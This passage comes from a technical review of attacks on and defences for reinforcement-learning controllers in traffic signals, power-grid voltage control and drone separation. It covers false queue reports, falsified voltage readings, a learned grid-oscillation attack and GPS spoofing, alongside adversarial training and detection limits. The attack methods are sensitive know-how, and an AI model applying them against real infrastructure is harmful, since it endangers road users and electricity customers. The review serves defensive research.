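| 25 | 83.73 | 70.58 | 13.15 | 329 |
| 30 | 84.48 | 70.60 | 13.88 | 416 |

The total saving grows with the group, while the saving per vehicle falls from about 19 to 14 seconds. Between groups of 5 and 30, the saving per vehicle fell by 5.1 seconds. Of this, 3.5 seconds arose because the vehicles that joined later had faced shorter delays under honest reporting. The other 1.6 seconds came from slower journeys while colluding. Competition for green lights, as in the example of the two roads, can therefore explain only the smaller part of the fall. Members of the larger group also waited slightly less at the signals, 0.87 seconds on average compared with 1.00 in the group of five. These figures come from a single set of vehicles, so the experiment provides only weak evidence about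 how competition limits an attack.

### One false queue at a junction in Cologne

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) studies an attacker with fewer accomplices and less information. The target is a single learner that controls one simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds it picks one of eight signal phases, based on the queue length in each of eight lanes and how long the first vehicle in each queue has waited. The attacker can only exaggerate the queues in the two lanes of one approach road, and knows only the conditions there and which phase the signal chose.

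The attacker first trains a surrogate policy to predict the signal's choices from this partial view, then uses PGD on the surrogate to choose false queue lengths. The surrogate predicted 79 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on all eight lanes, but the attack worked about equally well with either. The table shows the average waiting time across the whole network when the attacker can add up to 10 or 20 vehicles to each of its two lanes. Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds.

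| How the attacker chooses the false queue | Up to 10 per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on all lanes | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Surrogate trained on the attacker's own approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| A random amount | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

As in Monaco, a simple exaggeration worked as well as a learned one. Even full access to the victim's policy gave no clear advantage under the same restrictions. In a separate comparison with up to 10 vehicles per lane, the average wait was 17.0 seconds under the white-box attack and 16.4 seconds under the surrogate attack. It reached 56.4 seconds only when the white-box attacker could alter every input in either direction.

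With 10 extra vehicles per lane in the false queue, the signal gave the attacker's approach too much green, raising its share from 46 to 66 per cent. Average waiting time fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on that approach but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. A selfish driver would have gained little at this junction because there was hardly any delay to avoid.

Under each of these exaggerated-queue attacks, the learned signal still kept the average wait below the 38.9 seconds that a fixed timing plan produced at the same junction without an attack. The attacked policy was unusually vulnerable. Across five other policies trained in the same way, the attack with 10 vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

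Saleh and colleagues also list earlier attacks on traffic signals with several learners, including a 2024 method that alters observations only when a selection rule marks the moment as critical. They rebuilt this rule for their single junction, where it acted on 4 per cent of decisions and had no measurable effect. They caution that the rule would need retuning for each junction, so their result is weak evidence of how the method performs against MARL signals.

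### Attacks on networks of signals, and repairing the data

In *MDRC*, a defence study, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers for simulated networks in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. In one of these controllers, Advanced-CoLight, all junctions share a policy network that takes in data from their neighbours. In a test on 12 junctions in Jinan, the attacker queried this controller to find changes to its observations that would lead to poor decisions. The average journey then took 521 seconds, compared with 428 under a fixed timing plan. With the same controller in Hangzhou, random noise alone raised the average to 568 seconds, compared with 407 under fixed timing. Both attacks could alter the data much more freely than a vehicle that sends false reports, which may explain why the learned controller lost its advantage here but kept it in Cologne.

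The defence, also called MDRC, tries to reconstruct the true traffic data before they reach the controller. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noisy data into realistic data in small steps. Earlier traffic states and signal choices guide the reconstruction. In the Jinan case, MDRC reduced the average journey to 286 seconds, compared with 388 for RobustLight, an earlier defence. RobustLight did better in some other tests. With a different controller and random noise, for example, journeys took 363 seconds with RobustLight and 400 with MDRC.

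Li and colleagues tested parts of the system outside simulation as well. They removed half of the channels from an hour of real detector readings, and the model recovered much of the missing pattern. They also ran a controller for about nine hours with radars and a commercial signal controller at a real junction, but timed the recovery model separately. These results show that the model is fast enough for live control, but provide no evidence that it would stop an attack at the junction.

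MDRC relies on another program to detect suspect data, but the experiments skipped this step and applied the repair directly to the attacked data. They also did not test false vehicle reports, which could be harder to repair than noise because a queue of ten invented cars may look just like a queue of ten real ones.

### Defences against false reports

The attackers in Monaco are legitimate road users with valid credentials and a reason to send false reports. Authentication can confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that its content is true. Qu and colleagues assume that a colluding vehicle holds several certificates, each of which passes verification as a separate vehicle. In Cologne, an attacker who controls the unit that summarizes the traffic on one approach would need only one valid credential to send an inflated total.

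Qu and colleagues recommend stricter rules on certificates, which would help against vehicles that pose as several, but they note that privacy concerns may make this difficult. A vehicle with one permanent certificate is easy to track. Their results suggest that even a partial limit would reduce the benefit of posing as several vehicles. In one group of 30, the average wait was 14.8 seconds when everyone was honest, 6.1 seconds when each vehicle could claim to be at most three, and 0.9 seconds when each could claim to be ten.

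They also suggest updating the signals' policies often, since attackers need time to learn how to exploit them. They estimate that 1,000 training runs would take at least a year on real roads. Frequent updates would do little against the greedy strategy, which requires no learning and achieves nearly the same result.

Saleh and colleagues propose plausibility checks, such as a limit on how fast a queue can grow, but have not tested them. Suppose at most one car can join a lane every two seconds. The queue could then grow by no more than five cars in the ten seconds between decisions, so a jump of ten would fail the check. An attacker could still add five false cars in each of two intervals if no real cars were arriving. They therefore recommend testing any check against attackers who adapt to it.

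A check that compares vehicles' reports with road sensor data would be harder to evade, because a false report of 13 cars would conflict with a camera's count of four. None of these studies tested such a check. It also can't be used at junctions without sensors, where reports are most useful, and a signal with sensors covering every lane may not need the reports at all.

These studies also do not test adversarial training against false vehicle reports, though related work suggests that it could help in some conditions and worsen performance in others. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that learned signal controllers withstood sensor failures only if they were trained with them. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), Pei, Borger and colleagues retrained the agents at nine simulated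 junctions in Athens for the worst traffic patterns they could estimate, but did not falsify the agents' data. In *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for moving signal control from simulation to reality, training under varied conditions reduced the performance gap from 47.6 to 16.2 seconds of travel time when sensor noise was severe, but increased it from 13.7 to 19.5 seconds when noise was mild.

Restricting the actions a controller can take can also limit the damage. The Cologne controller may select the same phase repeatedly, so a false queue can keep other roads waiting. In Huang and colleagues' design, a false queue could lengthen a green by at most 8 seconds per cycle with $\lambda = 2$, and every other phase would still receive its minimum green. Nobody has measured this benefit by attacking the design, and the same limit would slow its response to a real surge in traffic.

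## Voltage control in power distribution grids

A distribution grid carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Power used to flow only in that direction, and the voltage fell gradually along each line. Rooftop solar panels can reverse the flow when they produce more than the house uses, as they may at midday. This raises the voltage at the house, and the voltage drops again when a cloud passes.

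Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its intended value, in a unit written p.u. (per unit). A common operating range is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. If the substation holds 1.00 p.u., the voltage at a house along the line is approximately

$$V \approx 1 + RP + XQ.$$

Here $P$ is the active power that the house sends into the grid, where it can run other appliances. $Q$ is its reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle of the alternating current and does no net work. $R$ and $X$ are the line's resistance and reactance.

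An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current. It can also inject reactive power, which raises the voltage, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, give the most it can inject or absorb as

$$Q_{\max} = \sqrt{S^2 - P^2},$$

where $S$ is the inverter's total capacity. With $S = 1$, an inverter that produces 0.8 units of active power has 0.6 units of reactive power available. At full output it has none, so it can do least about the voltage when the sun is strongest. Other inverters may have to help, which is one reason to coordinate them.

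### How MARL divides the grid

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) models voltage control as a Dec-POMDP in which all agents share one reward, and provides an open-source simulator. An agent can control one inverter or a whole zone. *Attention Enabled Multi-Agent DRL for Decentralized Volt-VAR Control of Active Distribution System* divides the grid into zones according to how strongly reactive power at one point affects the voltage at another, and assigns an agent to each zone.

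The agents often depend on a central operator for information. In *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the network's owner collects the readings from every inverter in a region and sends them all to each agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Volt-Var Control* (2021), the agents act every one or five minutes, and the system operator tells them what the others did in the previous step. In *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020), a control centre trains the agents and sends the latest policies to the inverters' local controllers.

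A microgrid is a small grid that can run disconnected from the main one. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, give a compact MARL design for one with four generators, each connected through an inverter. The agent at generator $i$ observes

$$o_i = (v_i[t],\ v_i[t-1],\ \omega_i[t],\ \omega_i[t-1]),$$

its own voltage $v_i$ and frequency $\omega_i$ now and one step earlier. Its action sets the reference voltage for the inverter's fast internal control loop. With $v_i$ in p.u., its reward is

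$$R_i = \begin{cases} 0.05 - |1 - v_i| & \text{if } 0.95 \le v_i \le 1.05,\\ -|1 - v_i| & \text{if } v_i \text{ is outside that range but between 0.8 and 1.2},\\ -20 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward is highest at exactly 1.00 p.u., and the large penalty discourages actions that could lead to a collapse.

### How a false reading can push the voltage too high

Suppose an inverter with $S = 1$ produces $P = 0.8$, and the line has $R = X = 0.05$. Let the policy choose $a$ between −1 and 1, the fraction of the available reactive power to inject, with negative values for absorption. The true voltage is then

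$$V = 1 + 0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.6\,a = 1.04 + 0.03a.$$

Suppose also that the policy has learned to bring the reported voltage as close to 1.00 as it can, and that an attacker subtracts a fixed amount from every voltage reading. The table shows where the inverter settles.

| Amount subtracted | Inverter's action $a$ | Reported voltage | True voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
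| 0.02 | −0.67 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 |

Once the false shift exceeds 0.05, the inverter pushes the true voltage past the 1.05 limit, while the operator's screen may show 1.00. The inverter is working properly and the policy is acting as trained. If the policy were still learning from rewards based on the same reading, it would receive the maximum reward of 0.05 when the true voltage should earn −0.06, so the attack would also poison its training.

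A neighbouring inverter could limit the damage if its sensor had not been tampered with. If it had been idle and could lower the voltage at this house by up to 0.02, it would start absorbing reactive power. The attacked inverter would respond to the lower reading by injecting more. With a shift of 0.06, the attacked inverter would end up injecting as much as it could while the neighbour absorbed as much as it could, and the true voltage would be 1.04 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 1.05, which is the limit. This protection depends on the neighbour using its own data, so an attacker who could alter the readings that an operator distributes to a whole region might make both inverters respond to false data at once.

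Software could also detect the error by comparing the reading with the voltage that physics predicts. An inverter that produces 0.8 units of active power and injects 0.4 units of reactive power should raise the voltage to 1.06 on this line, so a reading of 1.00 is suspicious. But this check needs an accurate model of the grid, and developers often choose reinforcement learning because they lack one.

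### Deployment status

MARL voltage control appears to remain at the simulation stage. In September 2026, Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) said that AI systems may come to modify grid operations as the technology advances. The article also notes that a laboratory at the university has tricked AI systems with false data in several studies. All the attacks on learned grid controllers described below took place in simulation.

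### Attacks on several learners

Shereen and colleagues gave their attacker a good deal of knowledge. It knows the microgrid's layout and electrical parameters, can read the voltage and frequency measurements of some generators, and can change some of these within fixed limits. A strong attacker also knows which controller the operator uses, while a weak one has to guess. Either builds a simulated copy of the microgrid and trains an attack policy on it with the reward

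$$\bar R = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

so that it gains whenever the generators' voltages move away from their intended value.

The researchers found the MARL controllers more resilient than the leading conventional ones, which use an explicit model of the system. Attacks on the MARL controllers did less harm and were harder to compute. One possible reason is that each MARL agent here uses only its own readings, whereas the conventional controllers adjust each generator using its neighbours' measurements, so one false value enters several calculations. If so, the advantage may not carry over to MARL designs that share readings across a region.

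In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) tested agents that cooperate by sharing measurements. Their simulated microgrid had 14 buses, or connection points, and six energy sources with inverters. The attackers either falsified measurements or altered the reference voltage on its way to the inverter. Both attacks disrupted the agents' coordination and made the voltage unstable, although the controller performed well in normal operation. These results are consistent with those of Shereen and colleagues, who showed that MARL did better than an alternative but not that it was safe.

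An attack on one agent can affect the others. *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, by Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, studies the control of frequency rather than voltage in a simulated 39-bus grid with three areas, each controlled by its own agent. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to two of the first agent's measurements, frequency control deteriorated badly in its area and also suffered in the other two. The disturbance outlasted the attack by several seconds because each agent's observation includes a running total of past errors.

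As a defence, Dini and colleagues trained the agents normally for 1,000 runs and then for another 100 with altered observations. For each agent they changed the observation by

$$\delta_i = -\epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_{o_i} Q_i}{\lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_i \rVert},$$

where $Q_i$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. This moves the observation a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. The retrained agents kept the frequency under control even when all three received random errors at the same time. The test was easier than the training, though, because random errors are not aimed at a policy's weak points. The researchers also warn that too much retraining, or too large an $\epsilon$, can harm performance when there is no attack.

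### Adversarial training for voltage control

Chung and Zhang tested targeted attacks on a voltage controller with only one learning agent. The agent sets 20 solar inverters, along with capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries, on a simulated 123-bus grid. It observes every bus voltage, the batteries' charge and the devices' previous settings, and acts once an hour. Its reward penalizes voltage deviations, power losses and frequent changes to the settings.

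The attacker has full access to the policy and can change every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u., using FGSM or PGD. For adversarial training, the researchers left the first 1,000 of 9,000 training runs undisturbed so the agent could learn the basic task. After that, they replaced the agent's next observation with an attacked one about half the time. The table shows results over 50 simulated days, counting one violation for each bus outside the range of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. in each hour.

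| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Average reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| None | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| None | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

FGSM lowered the ordinary agent's reward more, but PGD caused many more violations. The reward combines safety with other factors such as power losses, so it can be a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. PGD also needed smaller changes, with only 44 per cent of its altered readings changed by the maximum amount, compared with 92 per cent for FGSM.

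The agent trained against PGD had no violations under either attack, but the researchers used the same maximum change of 0.1 p.u. in training and testing, so the experiment does not show how the agent would handle a larger one. A change of 0.1 p.u. is already as wide as the permitted range and could make a reading of 1.05 look like 0.95, which an ordinary plausibility check might notice. The ordinary agent was also a weak baseline, with 650 violations when nobody attacked it. Agents trained under attack earned slightly higher rewards even without an attack, so part of their advantage may come from having seen more varied conditions.

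For several learners, Chung and Zhang describe a 2024 method by Yang, Liu and Wu that coordinates solar inverters whose observations an attacker may have altered. An attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much weight to give each input, identifies which agents matter most for the voltage at a given moment. Training also limits how much a changed observation can alter the policy's choices. In general form, such training adds a penalty

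$$\lambda\, D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i),\ \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i + \delta_i)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the action probabilities with and without the change $\delta_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A policy that hardly reacts to small changes is harder to mislead, but it may also respond too weakly to a real change in voltage. Chung and Zhang did not compare their own method with this one, so their results cannot show which would protect a group of inverters better.

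### Earlier attacks that used the grid itself

Two older studies trained an attacker to act on the grid without falsifying any data. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked single-agent controllers that had done well in the Learning to Run a Power Network competition. These controllers reroute power and adjust generators to prevent blackouts. Once every 50 time steps, the trained attacker could disconnect one power line from a set of about a sixth of the lines. On a 14-bus grid, the attacker cut one winning controller's average time to a blackout from 813 steps to 160, while random disconnections cut it to 343.

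On a larger grid, an attacker trained against the third-placed controller, without access to the winning controller, reduced the winner's time from 790 steps to 118. Keeping a policy secret would therefore give limited protection.

Pan and colleagues then retrained the winning controller while an attacker disconnected lines. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout on part of a 118-bus grid. The maximum is 864 steps, or three days.

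| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against random disconnections gave no protection against the learned attacker. Chung and Zhang found a milder version of this problem when their FGSM-trained agent still had 257 violations under PGD. Adversarial training seems to protect mainly against attacks no stronger than those used in training. Even the best controller here lasted less than half as long under the learned attack as without one.

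Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, studied a hostile participant. DERs, or distributed energy resources, are small sources such as solar panels and batteries. One learning attacker controlled the solar plants at three buses of a simulated medium-voltage grid. The victims were not learners. Six other buses had controllers that followed a fixed rule,

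$$q(t+1) = \big[\,q(t) - D\,(V(t) - 1)\,\big]^{+},$$

where $q$ is the reactive power, $D$ sets how strongly the controller reacts, and the brackets keep the result within the inverter's capacity. Each controller responds to the last voltage it measured, which an attacker can exploit. The attacker injects as much reactive power as it can, which raises the voltage, and the others begin to absorb. It then switches to absorbing while they are still doing so, and the voltage swings further than the attacker could have moved it alone. An earlier analysis by Ju and Lin found that the attacker could nearly double its own effect in this way.

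Veith and colleagues first programmed this oscillation by hand. With realistic July weather, it drove the voltage above 1.25 p.u., and after two or three swings the simulator could no longer find a solution. A learning attacker then rediscovered the method without knowing the grid's layout or the victims' rule, and it alternated faster than the hand-written version.

The researchers chose conditions that favoured the attack. Each solar plant had an unusually large capacity of 50 MVA, and the simulation left out rules that would have made a real operator disconnect the attacker after the first swing. Learned voltage controllers also react to measured voltages, so they might be vulnerable to the same attack, but this experiment did not test any.

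### When a learner can detect a man in the middle

An attacker who controls the whole connection between a controller and its equipment can hide the damage by sending the controller fake measurements. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) works out when a single model-free agent can detect this attack. Such an agent learns how good its actions are without learning a model of the system.

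The attacker begins by watching the system for $t_b$ time steps to estimate how it moves from state to state. It then takes over the real system and sends the agent false states that fit this estimate. The agent has its own estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the value of the best action there. After each step it computes

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s'),$$

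where $r$ is the reward it received and $s'$ the next state it was shown. The agent averages $d$ separately for each pair of state and action. If its estimates were perfect and the feedback genuine, every average would settle at zero.

Real estimates have errors. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be an upper limit on the error in $\hat Q$. With genuine feedback, each average then stays within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ of zero. False feedback shifts the averages because the attacker's picture of the system is also imperfect. If $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest such shift for any pair, each average ends up at least $\Phi_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ from zero. The agent can separate the two cases if

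$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the agent raises an alarm when an average exceeds 0.14, and the guarantee holds if the attacker's errors cause shifts of more than 0.28. If the attacker interferes only half the time, the shifts must exceed 0.56. An attacker with a perfect model causes no shift, so this method cannot detect it.

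Rani and Franceschetti also proved that the agent's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, whatever detection method it uses. Their own method achieves this, with a learning time that scales as

$$t_b\, \frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The fraction is about 9 for $\gamma = 0.4$, the value in their experiment. It is about 32 million for $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used by Chung and Zhang and also by Dini and colleagues. The formula describes how the time scales, not its exact value, but it suggests that the guarantee could take a very long time to obtain for controllers that plan far ahead.

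The experiment used one agent moving among 11 positions on a line, with some randomness in each step, rather than a power grid. Across 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theory predicts.

The proof requires a finite set of states that the agent fully observes, fixed dynamics, and an attack that lasts long enough for the averages to settle. Several of these assumptions would be hard to meet in MARL voltage control, where an inverter measures continuous voltages at one point in the grid, and weather and demand keep changing. If other agents update their policies, the averages could also drift without any attack and cause false alarms. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and changes after training to future work.

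### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers' access could have allowed them to interrupt generation, but even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid.

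The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each substation had a combined firewall and remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and did not require a second login factor. Many devices behind it still had their default passwords. Remote terminal units pass measurements and commands between the substation and the grid operator. At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to these units and installed corrupted firmware that made them restart endlessly. On units from another manufacturer, they deleted all the files.

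The same attackers also tried to erase data at a large heat and power plant, but security software stopped them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers reached it through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. They briefly shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the heating stayed on. The Hacker News (2026), a trade publication, reports that CERT Polska linked the December attacks to a unit of Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

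CERT Polska mentions no learned controller in its account of the farms. The attackers used passwords and known weaknesses to break conventional equipment, so the incident is not evidence that anyone has attacked reinforcement learning on a grid. It does make a common assumption in the simulated studies, that an attacker can alter measurements, more plausible, because the attackers gained administrative access to the devices that carry measurements. They destroyed the devices, but the same access might have let them send false readings.

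The incident also matters for designs in which a control centre sends new policies to inverters. Some of the damaged terminal units could check the digital signature on new firmware, which should have blocked the corrupted version, but nobody had enabled the feature. Even if it had been enabled, a flaw in the older software would have let the attackers bypass it. A policy file sent to an inverter over a similar link would need the same kind of check, and the operator would have to enable it.

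## Drones that broadcast GPS positions

Separation assurance means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Radar can verify an airliner's reported position, but traffic management for small drones relies on the drones' own reports. Each drone gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it through Remote ID, an identification system under US aviation rules. Nearby drones use these broadcasts to avoid it.

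MARL suits the task of keeping drones a safe distance apart because each drone's choice of speed affects the others. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) is an early example. Such designs usually assume that the broadcast positions are accurate. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), for instance, assumes that aircraft openly share their states. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis et al., 2026) studies what happens when the positions are wrong.

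### How a false position spreads

In Zongo and colleagues' design, each drone is an agent that follows a fixed route and controls only its speed. At each decision it speeds up or slows down by 2.57 metres per second, or makes no change. All the drones use one policy network. A drone's observation is a table with a row for itself and up to five rows for other drones within 500 metres. Each row holds two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action. GPS errors can affect every row at once.

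Suppose drones A and B are 120 metres apart. A spoofer, a transmitter that imitates GPS satellites, shifts A's calculated position 60 metres away from B. The drones now appear to be 180 metres apart, so both may keep their speed when one should slow down. A's false position also reaches every other drone nearby. If A has five neighbours, the error enters six observations, A's own and its neighbours', whereas a false radar reading on Interstate 24 directly enters only two. If the spoofer shifted A and B equally in the same direction, the calculated distance between them would still be correct, but both would have the wrong distance to drones whose GPS still worked.

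Position errors also occur without an attacker. In cities, buildings reflect GPS signals, which can shift a position by 10 to 60 metres. Zongo and colleagues cite success rates of 5 to 40 per cent for spoofing in field demonstrations.

### Deployment status

The delivery companies Zipline and Wing have US authorization to fly packages beyond the operator's sight. Zongo and colleagues mention these flights as a reason to automate separation, not as examples of MARL in use. None of the studies discussed here describes a learned separation policy in service, and all their experiments were simulated.

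*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) cites a show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. Jamming blocks the signal instead of falsifying it, so the incident does not demonstrate any of the attacks below.

### Deriving the worst false observation

Zongo and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the drones lose. Let $S$ be the true table of traffic data at the next step. With probability $1-R$ the drone observes $S$, and with probability $R$ it observes a false table $\Xi$ that the adversary chooses. Every entry of $\Xi$ must stay within a fixed distance of the truth,

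$$|\Xi_{ij} - S_{ij}| \le \kappa_{ij}.$$

The limits are 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. A position can therefore move by up to 85 metres diagonally, and the apparent distance between two drones can be wrong by up to 170 metres. It counts as a near miss when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

The adversary tries to minimize

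$$r + \gamma\big[(1-R)\,V(S) + R\,V(\Xi)\big],$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. The reward depends on where the drones really are, so only $V(\Xi)$ changes with the adversary's choice. Writing $\delta = \Xi - S$ and treating $V$ as a straight-line function close to $S$ gives

$$V(\Xi) \approx V(S) + \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial V}{\partial S_{ij}}\,\delta_{ij}.$$

Each term of the sum contains only one change $\delta_{ij}$, so the adversary can minimize the terms separately. It moves every entry as far as the limit allows, in the direction that lowers $V$:

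$$\Xi^{*}_{ij} = S_{ij} - \kappa_{ij}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_{ij}}\right).$$

Suppose the estimate $V$ rises by 0.003 for each metre that another drone moves east and falls by 0.001 for each metre it moves north. The adversary reports a position 60 metres west and 60 metres north of that drone's true position, which lowers $V$ by 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24.

This closed-form expression is FGSM with a separate budget for each entry and the critic's estimate as the target. Adversarial training with PGD runs an inner optimization of several gradient steps for each attacked observation. The closed-form expression needs only one gradient, and the remaining work grows linearly with the number of entries.

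If the gradient of $V$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, the error in the estimated worst value is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\kappa\rVert_2^2$. Halving all the limits cuts this bound to a quarter. The network in the study is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, where the gradient jumps and no such $L$ exists. The formula is exact if all the permitted changes stay on one piece. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the gradient differs between pieces. Shifts of 60 metres are large relative to a 100-metre standard, so they may well cross several edges.

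A second limitation is that the formula looks for the false observation with the lowest estimated value, $V(\Xi)$, which may not be the one that causes the most dangerous action. Reward falls as other drones come closer, so the formula will tend to make traffic look nearer than it is. A drone that brakes needlessly in response can still cause a conflict with a drone behind it, but an attacker who wanted a collision might do better to make traffic look further away. This is an inference from the equations, and the study did not compare the two kinds of attack.

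### Training against the perturbation

The researchers first trained a policy and critic on accurate observations with PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to several agents. They froze both networks and trained a second pair while an attack program replaced observations with $\Xi^{*}$ at rates from 0 to 50 per cent.

The attack program always used the frozen critic's gradient. This kept the attack aimed at the same weaknesses throughout training, but it also meant the new policy never trained against an attacker who adapted to it.

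Training the new policy involved two penalties, each with a weight of 0.01. The first penalized the policy for choosing differently on true and false observations, similar to the penalty described earlier for solar inverters. The second penalized it for departing from the frozen policy on accurate data. Both were necessary. With only the first, training became unstable and the drones had many near misses even without corruption. With only the second, performance fell sharply once $R$ passed about 0.5.

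Zongo and colleagues also proved that corruption lowers the expected total reward by at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the estimated future reward and $B$ limits the average difference between the policy's choices on true and false data. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $R = 0.35$, the fraction is about 35. Two values between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ can never differ by more than $2Q_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0017. The researchers do not report the value that training achieved. The bound also concerns average reward, so it does not guarantee any particular number of near misses.

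### Near misses in simulation

The tests used BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, with two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross once and later merge. The simulated drones were modelled on Amazon's MK30, with a cruising speed of 20 metres per second. They entered each route at random times at least 30 seconds apart, which Zongo and colleagues call high-density traffic. At cruising speed, drones on the same route are therefore at least 600 metres apart, with at most about 17 on each route at once, so most conflicts should arise where the routes meet.

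The table gives the number of near misses per simulated episode, averaged over 100 episodes. The paper's abstract calls these near misses collisions.

| Corruption probability $R$ | Ordinary policy | Policy trained under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near zero | Near zero |
| 0.25 | Near zero | Near zero |
| 0.35 | Rising steeply | Near zero |
| 0.95 | About 18 | About 5 |

The policy trained under attack had almost no near misses at 35 per cent corruption, but this is less impressive given that the ordinary policy had almost none up to 25 per cent. Training under attack helped more at higher rates, where the policy still had near misses but far fewer than the ordinary one. The ordinary policy was the only baseline, so the experiment shows that training under attack helps, but not that the closed-form attack trains a better policy than PGD or random noise would.

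The simulation also determines independently at each step whether to corrupt an observation, so at $R = 0.35$ a run of false observations lasts 1.5 steps on average. A real spoofer who has captured a GPS receiver can falsify every reading for as long as the attack lasts.

### Errors that grow slowly

In a drag-off attack, the spoofer first matches the genuine GPS signal and then moves the reported position away slowly enough that the motion remains plausible. At one metre per second, the error reaches 60 metres in a minute. Zongo and colleagues did not test this attack, and they expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. Their model also leaves out delayed and lost broadcasts.

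Some researchers aim to detect the drift or limit its effects during flight. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) addresses gradual spoofing of a learned drone controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes a safety filter for learned policies that keep drones 100 metres apart. GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.

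*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tests persistent spoofing directly. The system has a single learner, which steers a drone in three dimensions among moving obstacles. The obstacles broadcast their positions but follow fixed paths, so they cannot react to the drone's mistakes.

The researchers began with a policy that had learned to withstand interference with its actions. They then exposed it to PGD attacks on its observations, raising the attack budget in small steps from 2 to 5. At each stage, training compared the critic's prediction errors,

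$$r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

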